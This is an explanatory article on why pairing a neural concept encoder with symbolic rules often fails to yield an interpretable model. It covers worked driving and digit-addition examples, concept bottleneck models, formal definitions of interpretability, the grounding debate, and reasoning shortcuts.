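# Why joining a neural concept encoder to a symbolic reasoner often fails to give an interpretable model

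## The two parts of a neurosymbolic model

Neurosymbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that combines neural networks with explicit rules. A neural network computes its output using a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks handle photographs, speech and free text well, but nobody can simply read off from the weights why a given input led to a given output. Symbolic AI, the older tradition, derives conclusions step by step from written statements, such as "if A is the father of B, then A is a parent of B", and a person can check each step. But somebody first has to turn the world into symbols, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) add in *Logic Tensor Networks* that purely symbolic systems cope badly with inaccurate data and outliers.

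A common design uses neural and symbolic methods for what each does well. A neural network, the *concept encoder*, turns the raw input into values for a list of named properties, or *concepts*, such as "red light", "pedestrian" or "this digit is a 7". A *symbolic reasoner* then applies explicit rules to those values to derive the answer. Much of the literature calls these two parts the "concept extractor" and the "inference layer". *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose programming frameworks in the field and finds that most follow this division. A symbol's *grounding* is the link between the symbol in the rules and the things in the world that activate it. In this design the encoder has to supply the grounding, because the rules contain only the symbol itself.

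People expect the model to be interpretable because the input affects the answer only through the concepts. The concepts have ordinary names, and the rules are written out. To find out why a car stopped, a person can check which concepts were active and which rule applied to them.

### Two examples

The first example is a driving task from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. The model takes an image and answers "stop" or "go". The encoder estimates whether the image contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian, and the reasoner applies one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go.

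The second example, digit addition, comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). The input is a pair of images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and the answer is their sum, so images of a 3 and a 5 should give 8. The concepts are the two digits, and the rule adds them. Each training pair is labelled only with its sum, not with the individual digits. An ordinary network trained on the same pairs would have to map two images directly to one of 19 possible sums, learning arithmetic in the process. Here the program already contains the arithmetic, so the model only has to learn to read the digits.

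### From concept probabilities to an answer

An encoder rarely delivers a plain yes or no. It gives each concept a probability, and the reasoner has to carry that uncertainty through to the answer. The standard way is to consider every possible combination of concept values. Write x for the input, y for the answer and c for one complete combination, or *concept vector*. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all concept vectors c that the rules link to y.

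In words, the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the concept vectors from which that answer follows. (If the rules allow several answers for one concept vector, or none, the formula also needs a normalising constant. In both examples each vector yields exactly one answer.)

Suppose that for some image the encoder gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, numbers that Marconato and colleagues also use, and that the two concepts are independent, so their probabilities multiply. There are four possible concept vectors.

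| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Answer under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

Adding the three "stop" rows gives p(stop) = 0.92. Subtracting the single "go" row from one is quicker: 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

Only the multiplication in the table assumes that the concepts are independent; the formula does not. Pedestrians and red lights tend to appear together at crossings, and a model that accounted for this would combine the same 0.9 and 0.2 into a p(stop) slightly below 0.92, though never below 0.9. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that independence is a modelling choice and that several neurosymbolic systems do without it. It is still a popular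 choice because it lets the encoder output one number per concept instead of one per combination of concepts.

Digit addition works the same way with more rows. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from (0, 9) to (9, 0), so the probability of the answer 9 is a sum of ten products. The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of concepts, and thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations. DeepProbLog, the programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues built around this formula, avoids listing them all by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which is often far smaller than the full table. In the worst case the circuit is not much smaller, and exact computation remains hard.

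### How the answer trains the encoder

Training adjusts the encoder's weights so that the model gives the right answers a higher probability. This requires a *gradient*, the rate at which the answer's probability changes when some number inside the model changes slightly. The practical reason for passing probabilities to the reasoner is that if the encoder passed only "true" or "false", a small change in its weights would usually have no effect on the answer's probability, and the gradient would be zero.

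In the driving example, if r is the probability of a red light and q is the probability of a pedestrian, then p(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q). The rate of change with respect to r is 1 − q, which is 0.8, and with respect to q it is 1 − r, which is 0.1. If the correct answer is "stop", training pushes both concept probabilities up, and the push is eight times as strong at the "red light" output as at the "pedestrian" output. If the correct answer is "go", training pushes both down. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for training networks, then works backwards from the encoder's outputs to calculate how each weight should change. The rules stay fixed throughout training.

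Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a game that has almost the same structure. A player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network has to recognise heads and tails from images, but the training examples are labelled only as wins or losses. If the heads probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 and the probability of a red ball is 0.5, the probability of winning is 0.96. Its gradients with respect to the two heads probabilities are 0.4 and 0.05, so the gradient for the first coin is again eight times as large.

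Digit addition shows how a network can learn to recognise things that no label mentions. A sum of 0 is possible only with two zeros. Once the network reads zeros correctly, a pair with one zero and a sum of 1 settles what a 1 looks like, and so on upwards. Most labels settle much less by themselves (a sum of 9 leaves ten possible pairs), but the same network has to read every image, so the constraints accumulate. In one experiment on a small and clean problem, a variant of the coin game with two urns, Manhaeve and colleagues trained on 256 games and reached 100% accuracy on 64 new ones. By then the networks classified both the coins and the ball colours correctly. In the driving task, a "go" label settles both concepts, but a "stop" label is compatible with three of the four rows in the table, so training on answers alone can settle on wrong concepts.

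### Other ways of joining the parts

DeepProbLog puts the rules between the encoder and the answer and computes with probabilities, as above. Logic Tensor Networks (Badreddine and colleagues) replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They also replace "and", "or" and "not" with smooth arithmetic operations, so that training can maximise the degree to which the rules hold. When the concepts are uncertain, the choice of operation affects the result. For the driving rule, an "or" computed as r + q − rq gives 0.92, while an "or" that takes the larger of r and q gives 0.9.

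Abductive learning trains the encoder by working backwards from the correct answer. When the predicted concepts do not yield that answer, the reasoner looks for a revised set that does, and the encoder uses the revised set as its training label. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with the example of handwritten equations. In the running example, suppose the encoder's best guess is "red light, no pedestrian" but the correct answer is "go". The rule permits "go" only when there is "no red light, no pedestrian", so the encoder trains on that as though a human annotator had supplied it. No gradient has to pass through the rules, so they can stay in ordinary logic. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) points out that usually several revisions fit the answer but only one of them is correct, and training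 on any of the others gives the encoder false labels.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) turns the rules into a training penalty called the semantic loss. The penalty is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules. Once trained, the network predicts without using the rules. For the driving image, the penalty, with natural logarithms, is about 0.08 if the right answer is "stop" and about 2.5 if it is "go".

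These methods differ in speed and in how strictly they enforce the rules, but they give the same answer when the encoder is certain. Marconato and colleagues note that if the encoder reads the two digits as 2 and 3 with full confidence, all four methods output 5. All four are also usually trained on inputs paired with answers.

### Concept supervision and the concept bottleneck model

These models are trained on answers alone mostly because concept labels are expensive. A log of human driving already records when the driver stopped, but somebody has to go through the images to mark every pedestrian and traffic light. Training on examples that include the correct concept values as well as the correct answer is called *concept supervision*. The two-part design allows it, and DomiKnowS, one of the frameworks that Sinha and colleagues compare, lets the developer attach labels to each concept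 separately. But one advertised advantage of neurosymbolic systems is that they can work without it.

A related family, *concept bottleneck models*, also predicts concepts first and computes the answer from them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models on triples of input, annotated concepts and answer. The model usually learns the step from concepts to answer from data, rather than using a rule that a person wrote. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey more than 100 works and find that a single linear layer, in effect a weighted sum of the concept scores, is by far the most popular form for this step.

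Koh and colleagues tried the idea on two datasets. One contained some 36,000 knee x-rays, where the answer was the severity of osteoarthritis and the ten concepts were findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other contained 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They compared three training schedules:

- in independent training, the answer part learns from the true concept annotations, separately from the encoder;
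- in sequential training, the encoder learns first and the answer part then learns from its predictions;
- in joint training, both learn together, with an adjustable weight on getting the concepts right.

On the x-rays, the models did about as well as a standard network without concepts. On the birds, the best of them misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Concept supervision clearly helped the models predict the bird attributes. They got about 3% of them wrong, compared with about 9% when the same attributes were recovered afterwards from a standard network's activations.

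Named concepts in the middle also allow *intervention*, which means replacing a predicted concept value by hand and observing how the answer changes. For example, a radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is an image artefact can set that concept to absent. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the recorded annotations. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on the x-ray task from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

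Koh and colleagues name the need for annotations as a drawback, and even existing annotations can be unreliable. The attribute labels in their bird data were so noisy that they replaced them by majority vote within each species: if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. Knab and colleagues describe background rules as one way to replace annotation effort with domain knowledge. A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from labels, whereas the neurosymbolic approach relies on the assumption that correct rules and correct answers are enough to determine them.

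### What proponents claim for the design

Marconato and colleagues list four benefits of these models. The first, performance, is that they can process images and other raw data as ordinary networks do. The other three distinguish them from ordinary networks.

Validity means that predictions comply with the rules. DeepProbLog guarantees this by assigning probability zero to any answer that contradicts the rules given the concepts. For example, if the encoder is certain of a red light, the model cannot output "go". The guarantee covers only the step from concepts to answer, so if the encoder misses the light, the car will drive on even though the model has followed its rule.

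Reusability means that a trained encoder can be used in new tasks with new rules. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote that their digit network could be "reused for arbitrary tasks involving digits", and their results partly support this. They trained their model on sums of single digits, then changed the program slightly and tested the model on three-digit numbers without further training. It generalised well, though its accuracy was somewhat lower because errors on individual digits compound. The ordinary network they compared it with could not handle numbers of varying length.

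This division is meant to make the model interpretable. A user can inspect the predicted concepts, follow the rules from them to the answer, and correct a concept that looks wrong. Knab and colleagues make a similar case for concept bottleneck models, and add that the division helps with debugging because a developer can tell whether a mistake arose in detecting the concepts or in reasoning from them. Marra and colleagues, writing as advocates of the field, say that neurosymbolic models can typically count as "interpretable by design", provided that the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. They also grant that a trace through the rules is faithful only to the symbolic computation and does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

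## What must hold for the combined model to be interpretable

A readable trace through the rules makes the whole model interpretable only on certain assumptions. The usual argument has four premises:

1. *Bottleneck*: the answer depends on the input only through the truth values of the named concepts.
2. *Meaning*: each concept means what its name suggests, so "red light" is active when there is a red light and not otherwise.
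3. *Rules*: the displayed rules, and nothing else, turn the concepts into the answer.
4. *Readability*: a person can follow those rules.

If all four premises hold, a user who sees the concept values can derive the model's output by hand, and that derivation is the actual reason for the output. If only the meaning premise fails, the user can follow every step from "red light" to "stop" and still be wrong about what in the image made the car stop.

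| What goes wrong | Premise it breaks |
| --- | --- |
| The encoder activates "red light" for pedestrians, and the answers stay right (a reasoning shortcut) | Meaning |
| The concepts are image patches or network features that nobody has identified | Meaning |
| A concept's score carries extra information that the answer comes to depend on (leakage) | Bottleneck, and often meaning |
| Input information reaches the answer by a path around the concepts (a side channel) | Bottleneck |
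| A second neural network writes or picks the rule for each input | Rules |
| The rule set, proof or circuit is too large | Readability |

A network trained with semantic loss does not meet the rule premise, because it predicts without using the rules once trained. Marra and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep the symbolic part explicit, so that a user can still inspect how the predicted concepts led to the answer.

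The bottleneck premise concerns truth values, but most encoders pass on probabilities. Suppose the driving encoder gives "red light" a probability of 0.4 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.4, independently. A display that reports each concept as present or absent, with the cut-off at one half, would show "no red light, no pedestrian", and the rule would then give "go". But the model computes p(stop) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 and answers "stop". The model hasn't malfunctioned, and stopping may well be sensible, but the displayed explanation doesn't describe how it reached its answer. Showing the probabilities would fix this, but the user would then have to add up combinations instead of applying one short rule.

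### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complain that existing definitions of interpretability give a designer nothing to act on, and propose one that does. Let m be the model's function from inputs to outputs, let h be the user's own way of reasoning, and let τ be a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

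τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

For the combined model to be interpretable, running it and translating its output must give the same result as translating the input and having the user reason from there without the model. Barbiero and colleagues call this property *inference equivariance*, and mathematicians say that a diagram of the two routes "commutes".

The running example uses pictures of zeros and ones in different colours. An unknown function takes two features, X₁ and X₂, and returns Y. The user translates X₁ as "is a one", X₂ as "is red" and Y as "is even". For the input (0, 0), the function returns 1, which translates as "even". The user reaches the same answer by translating the input first and reasoning from it. They read (0, 0) as "not a one, not red", conclude that the digit must be a zero, and know that zero is even.

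Any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a user who can reason in the matching way, so interpretability depends on the user. It also comes in degrees, since the routes may give the same result for some inputs and not for others. The driving model with the present-or-absent display is partially interpretable in this sense, because the display is misleading only when both concepts have probabilities below one half but a "stop" is still more likely than not.

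Checking the definition directly is infeasible for images. Agreement on the training examples does not guarantee agreement on new ones, so the check would have to compare the two routes on every possible input, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels. Concepts reduce the number of cases, since a table for K yes-or-no concepts has 2ᴷ rows, which is four for the driving task.

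Barbiero and colleagues show that this saving holds only under certain conditions. The concepts must keep the information that matters for the task, and once someone knows their values, the rest of the input must add no information about the answer. This is close to the bottleneck premise, stated in terms of information. The translation must also be *sound*, meaning that the translated name applies to the same objects as the original. For example, translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not. Soundness seems to cover the meaning premise.

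### Swapped meanings

Barbiero and colleagues then give an example in which the diagram commutes even though the concept names are wrong. A model has two concepts with Latin names, "nulla" (none) and "unum" (one), and an output "par" (even). Its encoder swaps the meanings of the two concepts, so for a picture of a zero it sets "nulla" to 0 and "unum" to 1, and the model outputs "par". A translation maps "nulla" to "one", "unum" to "zero" and "par" to "even". The translated concepts are "not a one" and "a zero", from which the user concludes "even", the same as the model.

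According to Barbiero and colleagues, this happens when several assignments of meaning are indistinguishable given the data and the model, and only additional information can select the right one. In their example, the remedy is to test which English concept each Latin variable matches and then swap the two labels.

A Latin speaker would at least have had a warning, since a rule by which "one" implies "even" looks odd, but nothing looks odd about the driving rule. Suppose its encoder activates "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. For an image with a red light and an empty road, it outputs "pedestrian, no red light". The rule then gives "stop", and a user who takes the names literally also concludes "stop". Because the rule treats the two concepts alike, the user and the model will agree on all four combinations.

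To catch the swap, the user has to go back to the image. The fuller, concept-based version of the definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* allows for this, because its diagram begins with the raw input and has a separate branch for how the second reasoner recognises concepts. If that reasoner is a person with good eyesight, and the model's "red light" translates as the person's "red light", the diagram fails for every image that contains exactly one of the two swapped things. A comparison that starts from the concept values tests whether the user can reproduce the rule, but it doesn't test the encoder, which is the part of these models that nobody can read.

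### Turning the knobs

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define the meaning premise more directly. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the scene, such as an object's colour or shape. The person turns a knob, watches the model's variables, and gives a variable the knob's name if it responds. The model's concepts are *aligned* with the person's if this game can succeed, which requires two things:

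- Each variable depends on a single property. While that property stays fixed, changing everything else in the scene leaves the variable as it was.
- As the property increases, the variable's average value moves in one direction only, always up or always down.

The first requirement, which researchers usually call *disentanglement*, isn't enough without the second, though many of them have treated it as a mark of interpretability. For example, a variable could depend only on the distance to the car ahead, yet change so erratically as that distance grows that nobody could tell from its value whether the car was near or far.

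The driving encoder with swapped concepts satisfies the definition, because the variables may come in any order and the user names them only after observing them. An encoder whose "red light" value falls whenever a red light appears also satisfies it, since a consistent fall is as informative as a consistent rise. But an encoder that activates "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians fails, because relabeling the variable cannot recover which of the two activated it.

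In a neurosymbolic model, however, whoever writes the rule names the variables before training begins, and people play the knob game afterwards only if they think to. The meaning premise therefore requires both alignment and the right name on each variable.

Inference equivariance, as Barbiero and colleagues define it, compares conclusions, and they say that their definition makes fewer assumptions about structure. The 2023 framework of Marconato and colleagues compares individual variables under deliberate changes to the world, so it assumes that someone could make those changes one at a time (they later extend it to human concepts that influence one another). For a two-part model, the stricter comparison of individual variables seems more useful, because the rules already ensure most of the agreement in conclusions.

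The concepts must also be ones the user understands, with the meanings the user gives them. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the doctor's patient. Even concept labels from an existing dataset may use a familiar word differently from the user. A model that reproduces those labels perfectly can then mislead the user.

### Replacing the names with tokens

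The suspicion that a program may seem intelligible only because of the names in it dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for what he called "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

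Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. The link looks much more dubious when the second node is renamed G1073. Yudkowsky goes further and replaces every name with a random token. The deleted names "don't grow back", he writes, and nobody could then say whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

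Applied to the driving rule, the test gives:

*Output G3 if G1 or G2; otherwise output G4.*

The model behaves exactly as before, but the rule now shows only an "or", which could equally describe a game that a player wins if either of two coins shows heads. We can fairly restore the names of the answers, since "stop" has a definite connection to the brakes. A reader then learns that G1 and G2 are each sufficient for stopping, but not what they are. They could be a red light and a pedestrian, or a fallen tree and a police officer's raised hand. Because the rule is symmetrical, it also doesn't distinguish G1 from G2.

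Richer rules constrain their symbols more tightly. If someone renames the ten digits in the addition task but leaves the sums unchanged, the original names can be recovered. For example, only one token gives 14 when added to itself, so that token must be 7. But this recovers only the token's role in arithmetic, and doesn't show whether the encoder activates it for pictures of a 7.

McDermott criticised purely symbolic programs, in which the HAPPINESS node contained only its name. A neurosymbolic model has an encoder beneath each symbol, so a sceptic can show G1 photographs and see when it switches on. The renaming test therefore doesn't refute such a model, but it does show that the English words in the rules don't support the meaning premise. The evidence for that premise has to come from the encoder.

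### Harnad's hybrid

Using a neural network to give symbols their meaning is an old proposal. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings supplied by the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument applied only to symbolic AI, whereas John Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment that inspired it, was meant to count against neural networks too.

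Harnad's solution had two levels. At the lower level, a network learns to pick out the features that distinguish horses from everything that might be confused with them, and attaches the name "horse" to the result. It does the same for "stripes". At the higher level, the system can define new symbols by combining grounded ones, such as "zebra" = "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes could then identify the first zebra they saw.

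Harnad's hybrid closely resembles a concept encoder with rules on top, but it differs in two ways that matter here. First, its network learns from sensory images paired with feedback that names them, which today would be called concept supervision. A driving model trained only on "stop" and "go" gets no such supervision. Second, the hybrid has no autonomous symbolic level. Harnad rejected the idea of a self-contained symbolic module that only needs connecting to cameras, because he thought it trivialised the difficulty of picking out what the symbols refer to. A rule program that a developer can edit and attach to an already trained digit reader is, in this respect, closer to the view Harnad rejected.

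An interpretable model doesn't have to solve all of Harnad's grounding problem. He notes that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that an automated dictionary can be useful without it. A user of the driving model need not care whether it understands what a pedestrian is, as long as the "pedestrian" variable corresponds to pedestrians. Part of his behavioural test still applies, namely whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Counting correct "stop" and "go" answers doesn't directly test any of those abilities.

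### Does grounding need interpretability research?

If the evidence has to come from the encoder, somebody may have to look inside it. The question came up in 2022 in the comments under David Krueger's LessWrong post *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022). Krueger was criticizing mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. He argued that if networks really are made of simple, understandable parts, it may be better to build systems from such parts in the first place. He compared the neurosymbolic approach to repairing a broken car with good components, which is easier than tinkering with a healthy elephant until it is safe to ride.

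John Wentworth replied that what we have is less like a broken car than like the Flintstones' car, which looks like a car only if we hide the legs running underneath. He was drawing on the post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, which applies the renaming test to causal diagrams. A diagram in which "rain" and "sprinkler" both lead to "wet sidewalk" seems transparent, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the labels, and the same diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. The post argues that connecting labels to the world is exactly what interpretability is about, even if it isn't the job of a causal model. We can't check whether a node labelled "tree" robustly represents trees any better than we can check whether a neuron does.

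Krueger thought this only tangentially relevant, because the comparison was with neurosymbolic methods, not with symbols alone. Much interpretability work also concerns how a network *uses* its concepts, which explicit rules specify. Neurosymbolic methods can also enforce useful properties such as modularity.

Wentworth then put the argument in neurosymbolic terms. Symbols will robustly mean what we intend only if we connect them to the right structures inside the network. It isn't enough to train a network to produce certain symbols and then treat them as though they had the intended meaning, for the usual reasons that maximising a training objective does not produce what we wanted. Wentworth was happy with the general plan of neural grounding with readable logic on top, but held that interpretability was a necessary step in it. Modularity is of limited use when nobody knows what the signals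 passed between modules mean.

Krueger answered that whether interpretability is necessary depends on how it is defined. If it means mechanistic interpretability as currently practised, the claim that it is necessary is false. The claim is also false if interpretability means understanding the grounding well enough to be justifiably confident in it, because the grounding could be good without anyone having that confidence. If interpretability just means having good grounding, the claim is a tautology. Krueger suggested that confidence might come from a principled understanding of how to train systems whose symbols have the intended meanings, or from empirical work, with or without reverse engineering. Krueger left open whether any of this would yield enough confidence.

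Krueger is right that the knob game requires no access to a network's internals, and neither does comparing concept predictions with labels on fresh images. But these tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, and a driving model will meet others, so Wentworth's "robustly" is hard to satisfy this way. Krueger's distinction between good grounding and justified confidence also counts against the label "interpretable by design". A design might happen to satisfy the meaning premise, but a user with no reason to believe that it does cannot rely on the explanation.

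Another commenter in the thread, Koen Holtman, sided with building systems to be understandable from the start and compared a deep network to a program that an amateur had tweaked until it passed every test. This is a good argument for explicit rules, but in a two-part model the comparison still applies to the neural encoder.

### When the rules are too long to follow

Marra and colleagues attach two conditions to the label "interpretable by design": aligned meanings, which amount to the meaning premise, and bounded reasoning, which amounts to the readability premise. The readability premise is easy to overlook because small examples are common in this literature, and anyone can follow a rule with two concepts.

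Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) gives the standard term, *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can use its input and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Rules have no inherent advantage by this measure. Lipton argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

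Even the simplest answer layer, a single linear layer, has 22,400 weights when it maps the 112 bird attributes to the 200 species in Koh and colleagues' data. Explaining why the model chose one species over the next most likely one could involve adding up 112 terms for each.

Length is only part of what makes rules hard to follow. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules in two invented domains and had them predict outputs, verify them and answer what-if questions. Larger rule sets slowed people down, but new intermediate concepts that the rules defined and then used slowed them down more.

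That finding complicates the most natural remedy, which is to break a large rule into small ones. Barbiero and colleagues recommend this together with *sparsity*, meaning that each step uses only a few inputs. If a rule over thirty yes-or-no concepts happens to split into steps that each combine two values, 29 tables of four rows each, or 116 rows in all, replace a single table of more than a billion rows. But each step produces an intermediate value that the reader has to remember and that needs a fitting name. Barbiero and colleagues also acknowledge that if the designer removes too many inputs, the model may lose information it needs for the task.

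Probabilistic systems add another difficulty, because systems like DeepProbLog compile the program a person writes into a circuit that computes the answer. The digit-addition program is a few lines long, but Marra and colleagues warn that such circuits can grow exponentially in size. When the encoder is confident, a single combination of concepts accounts for nearly all of the answer's probability, so a user can reasonably read only the program and ignore the circuit, as spreadsheet users ignore machine code. When the encoder is uncertain, the answer may depend on a great many combinations, and no single one explains it.

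Defenders of symbolic models can reply that how much more interpretable a symbolic model is than a neural network depends on the size of both. A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with its central point but objected to its title on these grounds. If five unlabelled parameters solve a problem that takes a neural network 5,000, the smaller model is obviously more interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is interpretable in any useful sense. Engineers also maintain large programs that none of them knows in full, because they can read any part they need. This is a real advantage over a network's weights, but being able to look up any part of a model falls short of being able to follow its reasoning from start to finish.

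Marra and colleagues do not say where the bound on complexity should lie. They also list it as an opportunity that combinatorial solvers can reason over millions of variables, which no human can do. Both points are reasonable, but a single model is unlikely to reason at that scale and stay within the bound. A computer can check a proof with millions of steps and certify that the answer follows from the concepts. The user then knows that the model followed its rules, but still can't explain why they led to that answer.

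## Wrong concepts that give right answers

The meaning premise can fail even when everything a developer normally checks looks fine. The rules are correct, short and fixed, and the model answers every training example correctly, but the encoder has learned the wrong concepts. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the formal definition that later work builds on. It defines a shortcut as an encoder that fits the training answers as well as any encoder could, but whose concepts differ from the true ones. The requirement of fit separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. If an encoder misreads some blurred 7s as 1s, some sums come out wrong, and further training tends to reduce the error. A shortcut produces no wrong sums, so training has nothing to correct.

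### The map from intended to learned concepts

The analysis can leave the images aside and compare concept vectors directly. Write g for the vector of *intended concepts*, the one that truly describes an image, and α(g) for the vector that the encoder outputs for such an image. For a correct encoder α changes nothing, so α(g) = g. If β stands for the rules, which turn a concept vector into an answer, the model answers every training example correctly when

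β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

This condition requires the rules to give the same answer before and after applying α. Any α other than the identity that satisfies it is a reasoning shortcut. For example, the α of the swapped driving encoder from the previous section exchanges "red light, no pedestrian" with "pedestrian, no red light", and the rule gives "stop" for both. The definition also covers an encoder that correctly identifies every combination in the training data but misidentifies one absent from it, since α then differs from the identity on that combination.

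For simplicity, the notation assumes that an image determines which concepts are true of it and that each concept vector has exactly one answer. Marconato and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable for digit addition and the driving task. Under these assumptions, one can count the shortcuts.

### Two sums, sixty readings

The smallest example in the overview by Marconato and colleagues is a digit-addition task with only two training examples. Images of a 4 and a 5 have the sum 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 have the sum 5. One encoder reads each image by itself. It can fit both examples with the intended reading, but also with this one:

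| Image of | Intended reading | Another reading that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The sums are right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, and all four digits are wrong.

The readings of the 4 and the 5 must add up to 9, which allows ten pairs, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). The readings of the 3 and the 2 must add up to 5, which allows six pairs, from (0, 5) to (5, 0). No image occurs in both examples, so the two choices are independent and 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit. One is the intended assignment and the other 59 are shortcuts. In 24 of the 60, two different digits share a reading. For instance, the encoder can read both the 2 and the 4 as a 4 if it reads the 3 as a 1 and the 5 correctly.

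Here, two more training examples solve the problem by removing all 59 shortcuts. The first is a pair of 5s with the sum 10, and the second is a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8. The encoder reads both 5s alike, so it must read each as 5 to make 10. It must then read the 4 as 4 to make 9, the 3 as 3 to make 8, and the 2 as 2 to make 5.

### XOR, where the data are already complete

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the two bits are the concepts and the training data contains all four combinations. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the answer 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the answer 1. A map α fits if and only if it keeps every vector within its own pair. That leaves two options for each of the four vectors, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 256 possible maps fit, and 15 of those are shortcuts.

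One of the fifteen leaves (0, 0) and (0, 1) as they are, but turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). The first learned bit is always 0, and the second is the answer. The encoder has already computed the XOR in its weights, and the rule that a user reads only outputs the second bit unchanged.

There are fewer shortcuts if a single encoder sees the two bits separately, because it must then read both positions the same way. It can read each bit in four ways: keep it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. The two constant readings make the bits always equal, so they fail whenever the answer is 1. Keeping and flipping both give the right answers, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. Keeping is the correct reading, so flipping is the only shortcut left.

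The same method works for other rules. If M concept vectors share an answer, each can map to any of the M, which contributes a factor of Mᴹ to the count. The driving rule gives "stop" for three vectors and "go" for one, so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps give the right answers, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In 21 of the 27, at least two different situations get the same concept values, and renaming the variables cannot separate them. For complete digit addition, with an encoder that sees both images at once, the product is about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

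### Why more data need not help

The XOR training set already contained every combination, so a million more images would leave all fifteen shortcuts in place. This is an example of *non-identifiability*, meaning that the data cannot single out one solution. Marconato and colleagues give a short proof of the general result. If two concept vectors lead to the same answer, the correct encoder can be altered to output the second wherever it should output the first, and the model will still give the same answer on every possible image. Even infinitely many images labelled with answers would therefore not be enough to distinguish the altered encoder from the correct one.

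The proof requires an encoder flexible enough to represent the altered function, and rules that give at least two concept vectors the same answer. Large networks usually meet the first condition. The second is hard to avoid because much of a rule's purpose is to treat different situations alike. For example, a traffic rule gives the same answer for many combinations of lights, signs and pedestrians.

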